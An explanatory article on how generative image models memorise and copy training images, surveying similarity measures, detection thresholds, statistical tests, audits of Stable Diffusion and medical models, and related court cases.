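# Detecting memorisation and copying of training images in generative image models, and why a reference set matters

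## How image generators learn and which images they see

An image generator is a program that produces images after its developers have fitted it to a collection of existing ones, called its training set. Nearly all image generators are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at random values and change slightly with each batch of training images. To generate an image, a user runs the trained network on random numbers, often with a text prompt. The result may be new, or it may be a copy, which is an image that matches a particular training image by some stated criterion. A model that can produce a copy has memorised the training image, meaning that its weights contain enough information to reproduce it.

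A generative model can copy some of its training images and also make images that are not among them. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, fitted a small generator to 500 photographs and produced 500 pictures with it. By their criterion, 103 were copies and 397 were not.

Copying matters for privacy because research groups publish synthetic medical scans to protect patients. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) classed an average of 68.7% of the synthetic scans in their experiments as copies of real patients' scans. Copying also distorts evaluation, since a model that reproduces its training images can score well on image quality. In copyright law, courts disagree about whether a model stores the works it was trained on. The High Court of Justice in London ruled in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability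 AI Limited* (2025) that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion store none of Getty's photographs, in a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory reprints. The legal commentator Farmaki points out that the court had no evidence of memorisation before it. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. By contrast, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that the music generator Suno infringed copyright by storing songs in its model's parameters, though the law firm CMS notes that the judgment is not yet final.

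### Three families of generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator gives an image a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the image came from the training set. Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the scores of training images and lower those of generated images. The next step holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's weights so that generated images score higher. The generator never receives a training image as input, so its weights gain information about the training set only through the discriminator. Sampling an image takes a single run of the generator on new random numbers.

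An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short code (the encoder) and rebuilds the image from the code (the decoder). It cannot generate images on its own, because nobody can tell which codes correspond to sensible pictures. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, solves this problem by controlling where the codes fall. Its encoder returns a small cloud of possible codes for each image, described by a mean and a spread for every number in the code. Training draws one code from the cloud, decodes it, and adjusts both networks to reduce the sum of two quantities: the difference between the rebuilt image and the original, and a penalty that grows as the cloud departs from a standard bell curve centred on zero. The penalty makes the clouds of all the training images together roughly fill that bell curve. The VAE can therefore generate an image without an input image, by drawing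 a code from the bell curve and decoding it.

A diffusion model works by removing noise. Training takes an image x and some random noise ε, and mixes them:

y = √s · x + √(1 − s) · ε

Here s is the share of signal, between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the clean image). The network receives the noisy image y and the noise level, and returns a guess at the noise ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is the squared difference between the guess and the true noise. Subtracting the guessed noise from y and rescaling gives a guess at the clean image, which Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) call the clean prediction in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*. Sampling begins with pure noise. At each step the network makes a clean prediction, and the sampler mixes it with the guessed noise again, at a slightly higher s. When s reaches 1, the last clean prediction is the output.

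The generator applies text prompts through classifier-free guidance. Training sometimes omits the caption, so the network learns to predict the clean image both with and without one. At sampling time, the generator combines the two predictions as g · (with prompt) + (1 − g) · (without prompt), where the guidance scale g is greater than 1. This exaggerates whatever the prompt adds.

Running this process on full-size images takes a lot of computation, so most large systems, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models. *Identifying Memorization of Diffusion Models through p-Laplace Analysis* (Brokman, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. An encoder turns each training image into a code, and the diffusion model learns to remove noise from these codes in the same way as described above for images. To generate an image, the model starts from a code of pure noise and cleans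 it step by step, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The encoder and decoder form an autoencoder, which is normally trained before the diffusion model and may have its own training images. "The training set" of a latent diffusion model is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which part is meant.

### Why copying is built in

The diffusion loss has an exact minimum, and a model that reached it would be useless as a source of new images.

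The predictor with the smallest possible squared error is an average. Given a noisy image y, it returns the mean of all the clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability; Kim and colleagues rest their analysis on this fact. In training, the only clean images that could have produced y are the ones in the training set, since the procedure never adds noise to anything else. The weight of training image xᵢ is proportional to

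exp( −‖y − √s · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − s) )

where ‖·‖ stands for distance. At the start of sampling s is close to 0, the weights are nearly equal, and the clean prediction is a blurred average of the whole training set. As s rises, the division by 1 − s magnifies small differences in distance, until the training image nearest to y carries practically all the weight. The final prediction is then that training image.

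A example with two training "images", the numbers −1 and +1, is enough to show this. Their weighted average is tanh(√s · y / (1 − s)), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to +1. The curve is almost flat near zero when there is much noise, and almost a vertical step when there is little. We can start the sampler at 0.50 and run it in three coarse steps, once with this exact denoiser and once with a cruder one limited to straight lines (the best line for these two points is √s · y).

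| Share of signal s | Exact denoiser: input | Exact denoiser: prediction | Straight line: input | Straight line: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The exact denoiser ends on the training point +1. With many small steps, it would reach +1 from any start above zero and −1 from any start below zero. The straight-line denoiser ends on 0.30, which was not in the training set, and a different start gives a different number. Its training loss is worse than the exact denoiser's, but only the straight-line denoiser produces anything new.

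An output of 0.30 is valid if −1 and +1 were drawn from a population spread over the whole interval, but a mistake if the population contains only those two values. The loss is the same in both cases because the training points are the same. A diffusion model can produce new images only if its network falls short of the optimum, but that doesn't explain why real networks tend to fall short in ways that produce plausible images.

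How far models fall short of the exact optimum depends heavily on the number of training images. Majhi and Bagchi trained the same small network (3.9 million weights) on different numbers of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and took 500 samples from each model. With 100 training images, 483 samples were copies. With 200 images, 401 were copies, and with 500 images, 103 were. With 1,000 images, there were 2 copies in one run and 6 in another, and with 2,000 or more there were none. Training the 1,000-image model for three times as long raised the number of copies to 24. These results are expected from the argument, because a network of fixed size can come close to the exact optimum for a hundred pictures, less easily for a thousand, and more training brings it closer.

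We cannot assume that 1,000 or 2,000 training images are enough to prevent copying. Dar and colleagues fitted a latent diffusion model to 10,000 chest X-rays and classed 54.5% of its outputs as copies. Their criterion is looser than that of Majhi and Bagchi, who count a sample as a copy only if its distance from a training image is at most a quarter of the typical gap between neighbouring real images. The two studies also used different models, and X-rays resemble one another far more than holiday snapshots do.

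Duplicates have the same effect, because an image that occurs a hundred times in the training set carries a hundred times the weight in the weighted average above. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the technical experts on both sides of the Getty case agreed that certain prompts can make a model reproduce training images, most likely because of duplication in the training data.

A prompt can also single out one training image early. Kim and colleagues proved that, for networks that make the best possible predictions, if the loss on an image and its caption is low enough, the clean prediction with that caption is probably already close to that image at the first step, when the input is pure noise. Without the caption, the prediction at that step is close to the average of the training set. Guidance multiplies the difference between the two predictions by g.

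In theory, GANs have the same weakness. A perfect discriminator could pick out any generated image that is not in the training set, so the best a generator could do against it is to output training images, each equally often. In practice, a model's family is not enough to tell whether it copies. None of the thirteen VAEs and GANs that Majhi and Bagchi tested copied anything, although some were trained on as few as 50 images. Dar and colleagues, however, found that a relative of the VAE, in which a second network generates the codes piece by piece, had memorised between 40.2% and 58.3% of the training scans across their three collections of 3D scans.

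### The images a test compares

Tests for copying use three sets of images. T contains the training images, or a sample of them. H contains held-out images, which are real images from the same source that the developers kept out of training. G contains the images the model generated. The basic test is whether G resembles T more than it resembles H.

To a computer each image is a point in a space with many dimensions. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the distance between two pictures is the distance between their lists. The nearest neighbour of a generated image is the real image at the smallest distance. Pixel distance is a poor guide, though, when someone has shifted, cropped or rotated a picture, because nearly every number in the list changes while a person still sees the same photograph. So researchers usually pass the images through another neural network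 first, one that turns each into a shorter list, its embedding, in such a way that similar images get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common.

Dar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which is cosine similarity calculated after subtracting each list's mean from its values. For every training scan, they found the most similar held-out scan and the most similar synthetic scan. They set a threshold that 5% of training scans exceeded in their similarity to the closest held-out scan, and counted a training scan as memorised if its similarity to the closest synthetic scan exceeded the same threshold. They found that the models had memorised 37.2% of training scans on average, a result that would be hard to interpret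 without knowing that 5% would be expected with no copying.

Even so, the size of H matters. The knee-scan collection had 904 synthetic scans but only 226 held-out ones, and the nearest of 904 images tends to be closer than the nearest of 226, whether or not there is copying. Having four times as many scans could raise the figure expected without copying from 5% to as much as 20%. The measured figures for the two models were 40.2% and 48.2%, so the finding still holds, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 5% implies. The two X-ray sets were equal in size, so the 32.6% measured there can be compared directly with 5%.

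A statistical test turns this kind of comparison into a probability. It begins with a null hypothesis, here the assumption that the model has not copied, and asks how often a score as high as the observed one would turn up if the assumption were true. That frequency is the p-value. One way to compute it is to pool T and H, deal the real images at random into two new sets of the same sizes, and work out the score again as if one of the new sets had been the training set. After B such reshuffles,

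p = (1 + number of reshuffles that score at least as high as the real split) / (1 + B)

Majhi and Bagchi used 199 reshuffles, so the smallest p-value they could get was 1/200, or 0.005. They got this value for their models trained on 100, 200 and 500 images. The test is valid only if T and H differ in nothing except whether the model was trained on them. If H came from a different camera or website, the real split would stand out from the reshuffled ones even without any copying.

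By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. The p-value is not the probability that the model is free of copying, and a value above 0.05 does not show that nothing was copied. For example, the 1,000-image model that Majhi and Bagchi trained for longer had a p-value of 0.055, but it produced 24 copies of 21 different photographs.

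## What counts as a copy of a training image

To call one image a copy of another, we need a measure of how much they differ and a threshold for how much difference to allow. Exact repetition is a workable standard for text but not for high-resolution images, so Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used approximate matches in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. The threshold is partly a matter of judgement. According to Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, it may depend on the observer and on how varied the images in a class are.

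### Pixel distance

The simplest measure compares images pixel by pixel. Carlini and colleagues define the distance between images a and b, each a list of d numbers, as

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the distance between two images is 0 when they are identical and 1 when one is all black and the other all white. Carlini and colleagues counted an output of Stable Diffusion as a copy if it lay within 0.15 of a training image. Saving a picture as a JPEG file at quality level 50 changes it by about 0.02. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced an unmistakable portrait, but it was more than 0.3 away from every training image, so it did not count as a copy.

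Carlini and colleagues found by inspection that all 94 outputs that met the criterion were near-copies, as were 13 others that missed the threshold. Simple edits can cause such misses. Brightening a photograph by 0.2 throughout puts it at a distance of 0.2 from the original. Mirroring can produce a larger distance. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, its mirror image is at a distance of 1, the maximum.

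Plain pictures cause the opposite error. When Carlini and colleagues applied a threshold of only 0.05 to models trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes. A large plain background can also hide a difference in a small area, because the distance averages over the whole picture. Their tiled distance avoids this by dividing each image into 16 tiles, measuring the distance between each pair of corresponding tiles and keeping the largest result. Suppose two pictures differ by 0.4 in one tile and are identical elsewhere. The ordinary distance is √(0.4² / 16) = 0.1, which is below the usual threshold, but the tiled distance is 0.4. Carlini and colleagues used the tiled distance only to compare generated images with one another, and used the ordinary distance to decide whether an image was a copy.

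### Distance relative to other training images

A copy is much closer to one training image than to almost all the others. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a generated picture of a blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but was not a copy, because many other training images were about as near. An actual copy was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away.

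The most common rule based on this idea comes from Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*. If d₁ is the distance from an output to the nearest training image and d₂ the distance to the second nearest, the output is a copy when

d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

Gu, Du and colleagues describe the one-third factor as empirical and say it agrees well with human perception (*On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, 2023). *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) still uses it. The distances below are illustrative.

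| Output | d₁ | d₂ | Ratio | Copy by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.06 | 0.063 | 0.95 | No |
| Copy of a car photograph | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Same output, with a near-duplicate of the photograph in the training set | 0.07 | 0.075 | 0.93 | No |
| Same output, with an exact duplicate in the training set | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.00 | No |

The output is the same in the last three rows, but adding one training image changes the verdict. If two training images are a distance δ apart, an output at distance d from one of them is at most d + δ from the other, so the ratio is at least d / (d + δ). That can be below 1/3 only if d is less than δ/2. The more alike the two training images are, the more exactly the model must reproduce one of them before the output counts as a copy. With exact duplicates, δ is 0 and no output can qualify, so the test misses copies of repeated images,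 which models are especially prone to memorise.

Carlini and colleagues used a version that duplicates affect less. They divided d₁ by half the average distance to the 50 nearest training images, so a score below 1 means the nearest image is less than half as far away as those 50 are on average. With one near-duplicate and 48 other images at 0.24, the car scores 0.6 and still stands out, but with 50 exact duplicates it scores 2 and no longer does. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that two of the CIFAR-10 images its models reproduced appear more than 50 times in the training set. Removing duplicates from the search set (the real images in which one looks for a match) before measuring distances solves the problem for exact duplicates, but removing near-duplicates requires another threshold. The criterion of Majhi and Bagchi, a quarter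 of the typical gap between neighbouring real images, does not depend on the second-nearest image, so one duplicate hardly affects it.

Duplicates may help explain why two studies of CIFAR-10 disagree. Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 outputs of a model trained on the full 50,000 images. Carlini and colleagues found copies of 1,280 different training images among about a million outputs, which is at least 12 per 10,000. Carlini's models also differed from Gu's, and each was trained on only half the images, so the criterion for a copy cannot be the whole explanation.

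The choice of one third matters less when the aim is to compare models. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) repeated its analysis with 1/6 and 1/12 and found the same trends. For CIFAR-10, it also had to change the rule to search for the second-nearest neighbour only among images of the same class, because the second-nearest neighbour of a generated car was sometimes a deer.

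Relative distance does not filter out plain images either. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 images with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and inspected the ten with the lowest relative distance. Most were blurry and nearly a single colour, and they contained no detail specific to any training image.

### Embeddings trained to recognise edited copies

Somepalli and colleagues count an output as a copy if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that also appears in a training image with no more change than routine edits would cause. Pixel distance cannot test this, so they used embeddings, particularly those from SSCD (self-supervised copy detection). SSCD is trained on many edited versions of each image to give versions of the same image similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones. The score for a pair of images is the cosine similarity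 of their embeddings.

SSCD detects mirrored and recoloured copies that pixel distance misses. *MONET* (2026), which describes how a large image collection was prepared, compares SSCD with a perceptual hash (pHash), a short fingerprint of an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. SSCD found duplicates that the hash had missed because the images had been flipped, heavily cropped, shifted in colour or given a different background.

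Somepalli and colleagues compared ten embeddings on ten search tasks, using a score that reaches 100 when every true match ranks above every other image. In one task, they kept a square patch of a photograph and had a diffusion model repaint the rest. SSCD scored 96 at finding the original, as did DINO, a general-purpose embedding that they compared piece by piece. CLIP, an embedding trained to match images with captions, scored 9. But at finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark, CLIP scored 69 and SSCD scored 46. An embedding that is good at recognising what a picture shows may therefore be poor at recognising a copy, and vice versa.

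Somepalli and colleagues examined Stable Diffusion outputs with an SSCD similarity above 0.5 and saw a significant amount of copying among them. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a higher threshold, counting a prompt as memorised if its output scored above 0.7. Somepalli and colleagues required a score above 0.95 to identify duplicates within the training set.

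None of these numbers can safely be applied to other images. In a different model, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, Somepalli and colleagues found similarities of up to about 0.65 but no exact copies, and they suggest that some classes, such as theatre curtains, vary little. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports high SSCD scores for pairs that shared only a simple texture. Kriplani and colleagues advise using SSCD only on collections that resemble the one it was trained on.

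### Templates and copied parts

Online shops often publish the same picture many times with one detail changed. The Shaw Floors images in Stable Diffusion's training data, for instance, show a furnished room with carpets of different colours. If a generator reproduces the room with yet another carpet, has it copied a training image? Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, counts this as copying and distinguishes it from two simpler cases:

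- A *matching* copy reproduces the training image that belongs to the prompt. Webster generated several images from each caption and required the smallest squared pixel difference to be below 0.12, then removed false positives such as plain textures by hand.
- A *retrieval* copy reproduces a training image that belongs to some other caption, so it takes a search of the whole training set to find it.
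- A *template* copy reproduces a training image except in fixed places where the training images themselves vary.

To detect a template copy, Webster retrieves the training images most similar to the output and hides the variable region with a mask m, which is 0 in that region and 1 elsewhere. The method then minimises ‖m ⊙ (x − g)‖², where g is the output, x is a retrieved image, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Suppose the output matches a training image except for the carpet, which fills a quarter of the picture and differs in colour by 0.4. The ordinary pixel distance is √(0.25 × 0.4²) = 0.2, which is above the 0.15 threshold, but the masked distance is 0. The one-third rule also misses the copy, because the second-nearest training image is the same room with another carpet.

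Models can also produce template copies despite attempts to prevent copying. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed near-duplicates before training, but Webster still extracted 21 template copies and 4 exact copies from the model. The rooms are not near-duplicates by ordinary measures because their carpets differ, but the same sofa and walls still appear repeatedly in the training data. Whether such pairs should count as matches depends on the purpose. *MONET* lists SSCD matches between images with a common template as false positives because it aimed to remove redundant training images, not to detect copying.

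Webster's method missed outputs that were plainly copies if they had a slightly different crop or a small distortion. Kim and colleagues add that the published labels were produced under Webster's settings and may not hold under others. Later work has also changed what the labels mean. *Finding NeMo* (2024) generated ten images for each of Webster's prompts, labelled a prompt "verbatim" if its highest SSCD score exceeded 0.7, and labelled every other prompt "template".

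In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that the template category treats a harmless background and a copyrighted figure alike. Their method first compares whole images. If they do not match, it separates foreground from background and compares each part, so a copied figure in front of new scenery counts as foreground memorisation. It measures similarity with MS-SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. They also found that a single prompt can produce copies of as many as 17 training images in 20 attempts.

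They chose MS-SSIM after testing it on 1,500 outputs that they had labelled by hand as exact copies, template copies or neither. MS-SSIM sorted 91% of exact and template copies correctly, compared with 83% for SSCD, and they concluded that SSCD handles small local changes poorly. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. MS-SSIM and SSCD had nearly equal AUCs on the same task, 0.884 and 0.875, so the advantage of MS-SSIM may come mostly from better-placed thresholds. SSCD had an AUC of 0.992 but an accuracy of only 66% in distinguishing template copies from non-copies, which means that its scores separated the groups almost perfectly but the usual thresholds were in the wrong places.

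An output may also combine parts of several training images. Somepalli and colleagues give the example of a car from one photograph and a tree from another. A single embedding of the output cannot match both photographs if they have nothing in common, because two embeddings that are both very close to a third must be fairly close to each other. They therefore cut each embedding into chunks, compare the chunks one by one, and keep the highest score.

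A famous logo appears in thousands of training images, so nobody can say which of them the model copied. Carlini and colleagues therefore count near-duplicates. Their definition of memorisation allows at most k training images within the threshold distance of the extracted one. A small k indicates that the model stored something rare. Some memorisation is expected when k is large, but it can still infringe copyright. A generated picture of a coffee mug with the logo on it may not match any training image as a whole, but it is still a copy under the object-based definition of Somepalli and colleagues.

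### A new photograph of the same person

None of these criteria covers the portrait of Obama. Identity leakage, in which a model generates recognisable faces of real people from the training set, can happen without the model copying any image. *LCMem* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2025) therefore separates re-identification, which has to match two different images of the same person, from copy detection, which has to match an image with a degraded version of itself. It also combines the two tasks, because a generator may well produce a new, slightly blurred image of someone in its training set.

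They tested 26 existing methods on five collections of faces and medical scans, with corruptions such as blur, noise, rotation and JPEG compression. They set each method's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of images of new people. The table gives the share of true matches that each method found. They retrained ArcFace, a face-recognition method, on the same data as their own method.

| Method | Degraded copy | New image, same person | New image, degraded |
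|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 56.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| SSCD | 48.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| ArcFace (best version) | 43.0% | 44.4% | 6.3% |
| LCMem, teacher | 48.1% | 49.6% | 13.4% |
| LCMem, student | 69.6% | 43.3% | 20.6% |

Copy detectors fail to recognise the person, and re-identification methods fail on degraded images. LCMem is designed to combine the strengths of both. Its teacher network learns to recognise which clean images show the same person. Its student network starts as a copy of the teacher and learns to give a degraded image the embedding that the teacher gives the clean one. Both networks work on autoencoder codes, so they can check the output of a latent diffusion model before decoding. Even so, the student misses about four fifths of the degraded new images.

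SSCD found fewer than half of the degraded copies, although it had the highest AUC of any method on that task, 0.996. AUC measures how well a method separates true matches from random pairs of images. But a filter has to compare each output with every training image (122,825 in the face collection), and one of them usually looks rather similar by chance. The threshold must be high enough to exclude these chance matches, so it also excludes many real copies.

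### Medical scans

General-purpose measures work poorly on brain scans because all brains look broadly alike and the identifying details are small. Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, induced copying by repeating scans up to 15 times in the training set and putting an identification number in each caption. Three experts then labelled 13,170 pairs of real and synthetic scans as different, similar or duplicate. A method built on SSCD found every duplicate, but 71% of the pairs it flagged were not duplicates. A reconstruction of Dar and colleagues' criterion found fewer than 2% of the duplicates.

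SSIM, the single-scale relative of MS-SSIM, matched the experts' labels almost perfectly when the scans were aligned, but found only 1.5% of the duplicates after random flips, rotations and contrast changes. Scardace and colleagues propose DeepSSIM, an embedding trained so that the cosine similarity of two scans approximates their SSIM when aligned. They call a pair similar if its cosine similarity is at least 0.6, and duplicate if it is at least 0.85. After the same changes, DeepSSIM found 91% of the duplicates, and 87% of the pairs it flagged were correct. These results may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the experts' labels agree so closely with SSIM, which DeepSSIM is trained to approximate. On chest X-rays, after retraining, it found 73% of the altered duplicates, and 62% of the pairs it flagged were correct.

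*Memorization Detection Benchmark for Generative Image models* (2024) compares combinations of networks, training methods and distances on medical images. Networks trained with a triplet loss were best at detecting edited copies. This loss compares an image with an edited version of it and an unrelated image, and penalises the network unless the edited version is closer to the original than the unrelated image is, by a set margin. Results also depended on the distance used between embeddings u and v. The two best were the Bray–Curtis distance, Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ| / Σ|uᵢ + vᵢ|, and standardised Euclidean distance, which divides each difference uᵢ − vᵢ by the typical spread of values at position i, so that a few highly variable positions do not dominate the result.

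### From many scores to one

Researchers often summarise the similarities of thousands of outputs as a single figure for the whole model, and Kriplani and colleagues show how this can mislead. One common figure is the 95th percentile, the similarity that only 5% of outputs exceed. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 outputs are copies with a similarity of 0.9 and the rest score about 0.3. The 95th percentile is about 0.3, and it would stay there if the developers eliminated all the copying. The maximum similarity would reveal the copies, but one unusual output can determine it.

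They think it is better to count the outputs above a threshold, provided that one uses several thresholds. If a change to the model lowers the scores of 100 outputs from 0.72 to 0.68, someone who counts only the outputs above 0.7 could conclude that copying has stopped, even though the count above 0.6 is unchanged.

### Style, mode collapse and overfitting

A generator can imitate a painter's style without reproducing any painting. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of about 20 artists and their works. Some outputs closely reproduced a known painting, while others kept its style but little of its content. Somepalli and colleagues exclude style from their definition of a copy because judgements of style are highly subjective, many photographs have no distinct style, and the law does not usually treat imitating a style as infringement.

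Mode collapse means that a model produces nearly the same image from many different random inputs. It differs from copying, in which generated images closely match training images. A model can copy without mode collapse, for example by reproducing each of its training images equally often. The two are easy to confuse because repeated outputs are also a common sign of copying. Carlini and colleagues predicted a copy whenever at least 10 of 500 outputs from one prompt were nearly identical to one another, but some of these groups did not closely match any training image.

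Overfitting is broader than copying and includes any difference in how a model treats training images and comparable images it never saw. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues could extract only about 2.5% of the training images, but using the model's loss, they could identify 71% as training images while misidentifying 1% of images outside the training set. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports a similar effect in generated images. As training went on, their similarity to training images increased relative to their similarity to held-out images, which did not fall.

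## Finding copies by search and by signals inside the model

The direct way to find copies is to generate many images and look for each of them among the training images. Such an audit has six steps:

1. Choose the prompts. Auditors often use captions from the training set, because a caption can bring back the image that it accompanied in training.
2. Generate one or more images per prompt, each from a different random seed (the number that determines the starting noise).
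3. Compute an embedding of every generated image and of every image in the search set.
4. For each generated image, find the image in the search set with the most similar embedding.
5. Keep the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
6. Look at these pairs and discard false matches, such as plain textures.

Somepalli and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion 1.4 in this way in 2022. The model was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They prompted it with the captions of 9,000 random images from a 12-million-image subset of LAION, then searched the same subset for matches to the outputs, which required 108 billion comparisons. DINO had been slightly better than SSCD at finding copies in their own tests, but they chose SSCD for its speed. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity above 0.5 to some image in the subset.

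The true share of copies could be lower, because not every output above 0.5 was a copy. It could also be higher, because the search covered only a subset of the training data, less than 0.6% of over two billion images. The model could reproduce *The Scream*, for example, which was in the training data but not in the subset. We cannot correct the figure by scaling it up, because the subset was not a random sample. The developers had used it in the final rounds of training, and the prompts came from it too.

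Certain phrases in the prompts triggered certain pictures. For example, prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time. None of the outputs matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt, so an audit that compared each output only with that image would have found no copies.

Somepalli and colleagues also trained small models on celebrity portraits. With 300 portraits, most outputs were extremely similar to a training image. With 3,000, the model still produced blatant copies, but few of them. For a model trained on the whole collection, they measured how similar each output was to its closest training portrait. As a baseline, they measured how similar each training portrait was to its closest match among the others. The two sets of scores largely overlapped, so on average the outputs were no closer to the training portraits than those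 portraits were to one another.

### Looking where copies are likely

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues wanted to show that copying was possible, not to measure how common it was, so they looked where they expected to find it. They used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates in Stable Diffusion's training set. They put the set's size at 160 million images, far fewer than the two billion given by Somepalli and colleagues. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts and generated 500 images for each, or 175 million in all. To save time, they ran the sampler with fewer, larger steps, which somewhat reduced image quality.

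One study looked for groups of nearly identical outputs, ranked them, and only then compared them with the original images, without searching the training set for matches. It found 107 copies, 13 of which did not meet the pixel threshold. The first false match in the ranking came after 50 copies. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the copied images.

They then tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, on its 1,000 most duplicated prompts and found 23 copies, a rate of 2.3%. Stable Diffusion had produced 107 copies from 350,000 prompts, or 0.03%, so they concluded that Imagen memorises at a much higher rate. But the comparison is uneven, because Imagen was tested only on its most duplicated prompts. If all 107 of Stable Diffusion's copies came from its own top 1,000 prompts, its rate there would be 10.7%.

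Another of their experiments is better evidence that Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion. They tried to extract the training images that were least like any others. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, although none of the three had a duplicate in its training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

### Duplication as a cause

Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion occurred at least 100 times in its training set. This is weak evidence that duplication causes copying, because they had tested only duplicated images. The audit by Somepalli and colleagues used random captions, so it allows a fairer comparison. They counted how often various images occurred in the subset they searched:

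| Images | Average number of duplicates |
|---|---|
| Random images from the subset | 11.6 |
| Nearest match to each output | 3.1 |
| Nearest match, where similarity exceeds 0.5 | 34.1 |

The close matches had far more duplicates than the others, as we would expect if duplication causes copying. Oddly, the average match had fewer duplicates than a random image, but the sampling method may explain this. Suppose a collection contains one picture 100 times and 100 other pictures once each. Half of random draws will pick the repeated picture, although it is only one of 101 different pictures. The figure of 11.6 for random images is therefore inflated, and 3.1 may be the better baseline.

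Training on the same image repeatedly has a similar effect to duplicating it. Dar and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 X-rays and found that it had memorised 17.7% of them. When they cut the number of passes through the collection, the figure fell to 5.7%. Duplicates make copying more likely, but the three images from Imagen show that copying can happen without them.

### Why these audits give no rate for ordinary use

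The share of copies among all the images that users generate is

rate = Σₚ (share of requests that use prompt p) × (chance that an output for p is a copy)

An audit estimates how often the prompts it includes produce copies, but how often those prompts are used depends on the users. Suppose an audit finds that 90% of the outputs for a certain caption are copies. If one request in a million uses that caption, it accounts for 9 copies in every 10 million images. If the caption is the name of someone who is suddenly in the news, and one request in a thousand uses it, it accounts for 9 copies in every 10,000 images, even though the audit result is the same.

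We cannot get a rate by dividing 107 by 175 million either. The 107 are different training images, and the method could detect each one only if it appeared many times among the outputs. The prompts were also those most likely to produce copies. Random captions are better, but Somepalli and colleagues warn that they may still exaggerate copying because they contain phrases closely tied to particular images. Nobody has a standard sample of typical prompts to correct for this, and experienced users often add such phrases on purpose.

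In *The Files are in the Computer*, Grimmelmann (2024) distinguishes *extraction*, in which a user deliberately causes a model to produce a near-exact copy, from *regurgitation*, in which the model produces one whatever the user intended. Carlini and colleagues measured extraction. According to Grimmelmann, how often a model regurgitates depends on the design of the whole system, so the same model could produce different numbers of copies in different products.

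### An audit of medical models

This difficulty does not arise for a model that takes no prompts, because the only way to use it is to give it random noise. The medical models of Dar and colleagues take no prompts, so the share of copies in a random batch is also the share a hospital would release if it published such a batch.

They trained latent diffusion models on four collections and generated as many synthetic scans as there were training scans. They tried two widely used programs, MedDiff and MONAI, on the three collections of 3D scans, so each of those has two results.

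| Collection | Training scans | Training scans memorised | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary arteries (CT) | 242 | 43.8%, 40.5% | 91.7%, 83.1% |
| Knees (MRI) | 904 | 40.2%, 48.2% | 76.1%, 87.4% |
| Brains (MRI) | 1,000 | 24.8%, 30.8% | 37.3%, 51.0% |
| Chests (X-ray) | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The last column is higher because the models copied some training scans more than once.

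To detect copies, they trained a separate network for each collection on much the same principle as SSCD, using scans flipped, rotated or slightly changed in contrast. They used the threshold described earlier, which 5% of training scans exceed when compared with held-out scans.

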